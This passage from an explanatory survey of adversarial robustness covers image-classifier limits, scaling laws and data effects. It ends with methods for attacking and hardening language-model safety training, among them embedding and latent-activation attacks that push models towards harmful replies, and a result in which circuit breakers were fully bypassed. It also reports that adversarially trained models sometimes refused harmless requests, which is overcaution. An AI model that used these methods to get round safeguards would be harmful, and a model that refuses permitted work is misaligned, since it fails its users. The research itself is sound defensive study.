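Even if a robust and accurate classifier exists, it may be too large to build. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that for some well-separated datasets, ReLU networks must be exponentially large to reach high robust test accuracy, even though a simple linear function classifies the data perfectly. Networks that are robust only on the training images can be far smaller. Like the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, the proof uses specially constructed data, so it shows that separation does not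 guarantee a robust classifier of practical size, but it is only weak evidence about photographs.

A third position is that the trade-off comes from too little data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) studies noiseless linear regression, where a perfect and robust solution exists but adversarial training on a limited sample can still increase the ordinary error. It proves that robust self-training, which adds unlabelled examples and labels them with an ordinary model, removes the trade-off in this setting.

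If limited data causes the loss of clean accuracy, the loss should eventually disappear as the training set grows, but if photographs resemble the problem with weak features, some of it should remain however much data there is. The curves that Tsipras and colleagues measured cannot distinguish these explanations, because the curves end at the full size of the standard datasets, soon after the loss first appears.

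## More data, larger networks and language models

Standard image datasets may be too small for robust learning. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a wide network on PGD examples from CIFAR-10. It reached 47% accuracy on attacked test images, about 50 points below its accuracy on attacked training images. On MNIST, both figures were around 90%. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

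### Why robust learning needs more examples

Schmidt and colleagues proved that this gap is sometimes unavoidable, using an artificial problem with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each example is

$$x = y\,\theta^{*} + \sigma z,$$

where θ* is the average of the +1 class, z is a list of d independent standard normal numbers, and σ sets the amount of noise. The Euclidean length of θ* is √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1, and σ is at most a constant times d^{1/4}.

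One labelled example is then enough to build a linear classifier with at most 1% error, using w = yx as the weights. Each weight is mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels out when the classifier adds up thousands of coordinates. An attacker, however, can lower the score by ε‖w‖₁, which is a sum of absolute values, so the noise in the weights adds up instead of cancelling and makes the attack stronger.

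Suppose there are 10,000 coordinates, every entry of θ* is 1, and σ is 5. With one training example, the score of a new +1 example averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is almost never wrong. The weights have an average absolute value of about 4.1, so an attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 0.25 can lower the score by about 10,200, which cuts accuracy to about 47%. Averaging three training examples makes the weights less noisy and brings the error under attack below 1%. With 100 million coordinates and σ = 50, one example still gives high clean accuracy, but the same robustness takes about 120 examples.

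In general, averaging works once the number of examples n reaches a constant times ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that hardly any other method can do better. If

$$n \;\le\; c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

for a certain constant c, the expected error under attack is almost 50% for every learning algorithm, however much computation it uses. The proof gives the attacker the same n examples as the learner. From these the attacker calculates the best estimate of θ*, then subtracts it from new +1 examples and adds it to new −1 examples. If every entry of the estimate is within the budget, both classes now look the same to anyone who has seen only those n examples.

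How many extra examples robustness requires depends on the data. In another problem from the same paper, every coordinate is +1 or −1. Rounding then undoes any change smaller than 1, much as it does on MNIST, so one example is again enough for robustness. Building thresholds into a network's first layer reduced the number of training digits it needed on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

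### Unlabelled and generated images

Much of the extra data does not need labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part, where stability means that the prediction stays the same under attack. Checking stability does not require the correct label, so a network can learn to be stable from unlabelled images. TRADES uses a similar split.

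Extra training images can also come from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic pictures and can generate them in any quantity. An early-2022 version of the leaderboard in *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lets readers compare three CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, a very large WideResNet.

| Additional training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
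|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| Extra photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 100 million generated images | 88.7% | 66.1% |

The third network came a year after the others, so its training method may also have improved. Even so, generated images improved robustness about as much as real ones.

In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues varied the share of generated images in one training method. They used a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate to each other, and attacked it with 40-step PGD at 8/255.

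| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

The network trained only on generated images did almost as well as the one trained on the best mixture. The top row probably makes the benefit of generated images look larger than it is, because the network in that row went through the original training set 1,000 times without early stopping, which is how robust overfitting arises.

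More data does not necessarily close the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary networks. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved that in some simple problems the gap grows with the training set before it shrinks. On CIFAR-10, generated data seems to have narrowed the gap. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) lists a WideResNet-28-10 with 92.4% clean accuracy after adversarial training on generated images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reports 96.0% for the same architecture with ordinary training. The ordinary network was trained without generated images, though, and they might have improved its accuracy too.

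### How far scaling goes

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness on CIFAR-10 depends on the size of the network and the amount of data. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated images, using ten-step attacks and the TRADES loss. They then fitted the test loss under attack with

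$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The remaining letters are fitted constants, and B and E get smaller as the generated images become more realistic. A larger network reduces only the term with N, and more images reduce only the term with D. The loss E remains however much anyone spends.

Training takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, compared with a common estimate of 6 × N × D for language models. The attack accounts for a factor of about nine. Most of the rest of the difference is because a convolutional network uses each weight at many positions in the image.

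The fitted law gives the best balance between network size N and dataset size D for a fixed amount of computation. With 100 times as much computation, the network should be about 9 times as large and the dataset about 11 times. By this measure, the previous record holder had too many weights for its amount of data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 70.7% to 71.6%. Their largest run reached 73.71%, with 93.68% clean accuracy.

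Bartoldson and colleagues' law also predicts that accuracy will level off at around 90%, even with unlimited and perfectly realistic data. Approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Their largest run used a little over 10²¹. Extrapolating that far is unreliable, because curves with quite different final levels can fit the same measurements. The law covers only one family of networks. Outside that family, Wu and colleagues' largest vision transformer reached 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images after processing about 500 million images, the same number as Bartoldson and colleagues' best network.

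The highest published figure is slightly above that. In Bunzel's July 2026 survey of 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks, the most robust reaches 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues built it for *MeanSparse* (2024) by modifying Bartoldson and colleagues' network without retraining it. Before each activation function, they inserted an operation that replaces any feature value close to the feature's average with that average. If a feature averages 2 and the threshold is 0.2, every value between 1.8 and 2.2 becomes 2, so any small changes an attacker makes within that range disappear.

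However, the slope of this operation is zero throughout that range, which is a classic cause of gradient masking. Square Attack needs no gradients but is usually weak on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, so some of the 1.6-point improvement could come from a less effective attack. BPDA could test this by ignoring the operation when computing the gradient.

Progress on larger photographs has been harder. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* that earlier attempts to use generated images on ImageNet brought only limited gains. When they scaled up the data and the networks, the training loss oscillated and the networks overfitted to the attack.

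### When people misread the image too

AutoAttack fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team classified about 64% of the altered versions correctly, 25 percentage points below their accuracy on the originals. If people recognised every image that the network got right, average human accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%.

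Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the altered images invalid because they no longer showed the labelled object clearly enough. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%.

This challenges the assumption that a budget of 8/255 always leaves the label correct, but it may not limit what a classifier can do. The distances Yang and colleagues measured between classes are large enough that a classifier could in principle still trace a misleading image back to its original class. People cannot do this, and it is debatable whether a classifier should.

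The human average is also very close to the level at which the scaling law flattens out, and Bartoldson and colleagues see each figure as support for the other. But the human average depends on which network the attack targeted. Attacks on more robust networks tend to produce images that fool people more often, so a better network would probably give a different average.

### Do generated images inflate the scores?

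In *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025), Pan, Tang and colleagues argued that networks at the top of the leaderboard may have an unfair advantage, because the huge sets of generated images used to train them can closely resemble the test images in their features. Pan and Yao repeated the objection in 2026 and banned generated images from their benchmark, where the best accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.5%. That figure is not directly comparable with 75%, because their network was also much smaller and trained for a fraction of the time.

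The objection is strongest against comparisons between training methods. If one method has 50,000 images and another has 100 million, the difference in their scores is weak evidence of which method is better. It is harder to tell whether the scores themselves are too high. A good generator imitates the source of the test images, so its images should resemble them, and a network that trains on its images may simply have learned more about that source.

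A new test set of photographs from the same ten classes would help to settle this. Networks trained with and without generated images should lose similar amounts of accuracy on it, and a much larger loss for those trained on generated images would support Pan and colleagues. Sorting the existing test images by their distance from the nearest generated image would be a simpler check, although images close to many others may be easier for any network to classify.

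### Other kinds of change

All these scores are for changes of up to 8/255 per colour value. Other attackers can exceed this limit without making the image look very different. Under the usual Euclidean limit of 0.5, with colours on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker could shift a single colour value by 127/255, about sixteen times the 8/255 limit. *Auto-ART* compares robustness under several such limits and reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points across ten networks.

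Rotations and shifts go even further outside the limit. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel at a sharp edge white, a change of 255/255, even though the picture looks almost the same. The training objective does not include robustness to such changes.

Croce and colleagues tested four networks on CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained ones classified 22.0%, 31.1% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which they note helps on average across the full set of corruptions, including noise and blur.

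Training at one perturbation budget also does not guarantee robustness at larger ones. Schmidt and colleagues found that the largest training budget they tried gave the best robust accuracy at almost every test budget, while ordinary training usually gave the best clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the budget may not be able to increase much if perturbations of 8/255 are already enough to mislead people.

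### Moving the attack inside a language model

Language models need a different kind of attack because they read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can replace a token but cannot change it by a small amount. Attacks that search over possible replacements have to run the model many times for each prompt, so they are very slow to use in every training step.

The model does, however, convert each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before doing anything else. These numbers can change gradually, so PGD works on them. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) use this in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. Let e be the embeddings of a harmful request, h a reply that complies and r a refusal. The inner loop looks for

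$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; \log p_\theta(h \mid e+\delta),$$

the small change to the embeddings that makes the harmful reply most likely. Like the least-likely-class attack on ImageNet, it pushes the model towards a chosen wrong answer. The outer loop then minimises

$$-\log p_\theta(r \mid e+\delta^{*}) + \log p_\theta(h \mid e+\delta^{*}) - \log p_\theta(u \mid q),$$

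averaged over the training data. The first term makes the refusal more likely under attack and the second makes the harmful reply less likely. In the last term, q is an ordinary request and u a useful answer to it.

The last term is necessary because a model that refuses everything would do very well on the other two, much like the smallest MNIST networks that always predicted the same digit. The second term has no lower limit, since a probability can always get closer to zero. Training therefore has to cap it so that it doesn't overwhelm the other terms.

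Xhonneux and colleagues adversarially trained five models with 2 to 7 billion weights. The models became much more resistant to attacks made of real text, although training had used only altered embeddings. Standard multiple-choice tests of knowledge can miss over-refusal, so the researchers also tried harmless requests worded like harmful ones. Adversarially trained models sometimes refused these requests.

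In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) move the attack deeper into the network, to the hidden activations, which are the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. The attacker again changes them within a fixed limit to produce a harmful reply, and training adjusts the weights to favour the safe reply despite the change. The idea is that many different texts may lead to harmful behaviour through similar activations, so resisting one change inside the model protects against all of them. The method was more robust than an earlier one that trained on text attacks, and took far less computation. However, some altered activations may not correspond to any possible text, and training against those makes the model less useful without protecting it from a real attack.

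Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) combined the two approaches in *MixAT*, which takes harmful requests already reworded as text attacks and alters their embeddings. They counted a request as a failure if any attack in their set succeeded, much as AutoAttack does for images. By that measure, attacks succeeded on fewer than 20% of requests, compared with more than 50% for earlier defences, so training on altered embeddings alone had evidently left models open to many text attacks.

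### Is this gradient masking again?

A model that resists attacks on its embeddings but fails on text does not necessarily have a masked gradient, because the text may lie outside the range the embedding attack could search. During training, this range is usually limited to a small fraction of an embedding's length. Embeddings of unrelated tokens are often nearly perpendicular, and two perpendicular vectors of equal length are about 1.4 times that length apart, so replacing a single token usually goes far beyond the limit. Adding tokens makes the prompt longer, which no change to the existing embeddings can imitate. The model can therefore fail on such text, as an image model can fail on a rotated photograph, even if its gradient is reliable in the region that training covered.

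An embedding attack with no limit on the size of its changes can reach every text that a text attack can, provided it can change as many positions. It should therefore succeed at least as often. If it succeeds less often, its search has failed, and a misleading gradient is one likely reason. A tester could restart the embedding attack from the successful text, or from embeddings found on another model. If the attack then succeeds, the harmful input was already within reach during the first search.

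Weak embedding attacks have made one defence, circuit breakers, look more robust than it was. This method disrupts a model's hidden activations when the model begins to produce harmful content. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) made a few simple changes to the embedding attack and succeeded on every request they tested.

The choice of attack target can also make a model look more robust than it is. The inner loop raises the probability of one particular harmful reply, but a model can comply in many other words. Training may make it avoid that wording but still comply in others, and testing with the same target would then overstate robustness even if the attack's gradient were accurate. Tests of several image defences had the same weakness. For language models, a tester can guard against it by judging the reply the model writes.
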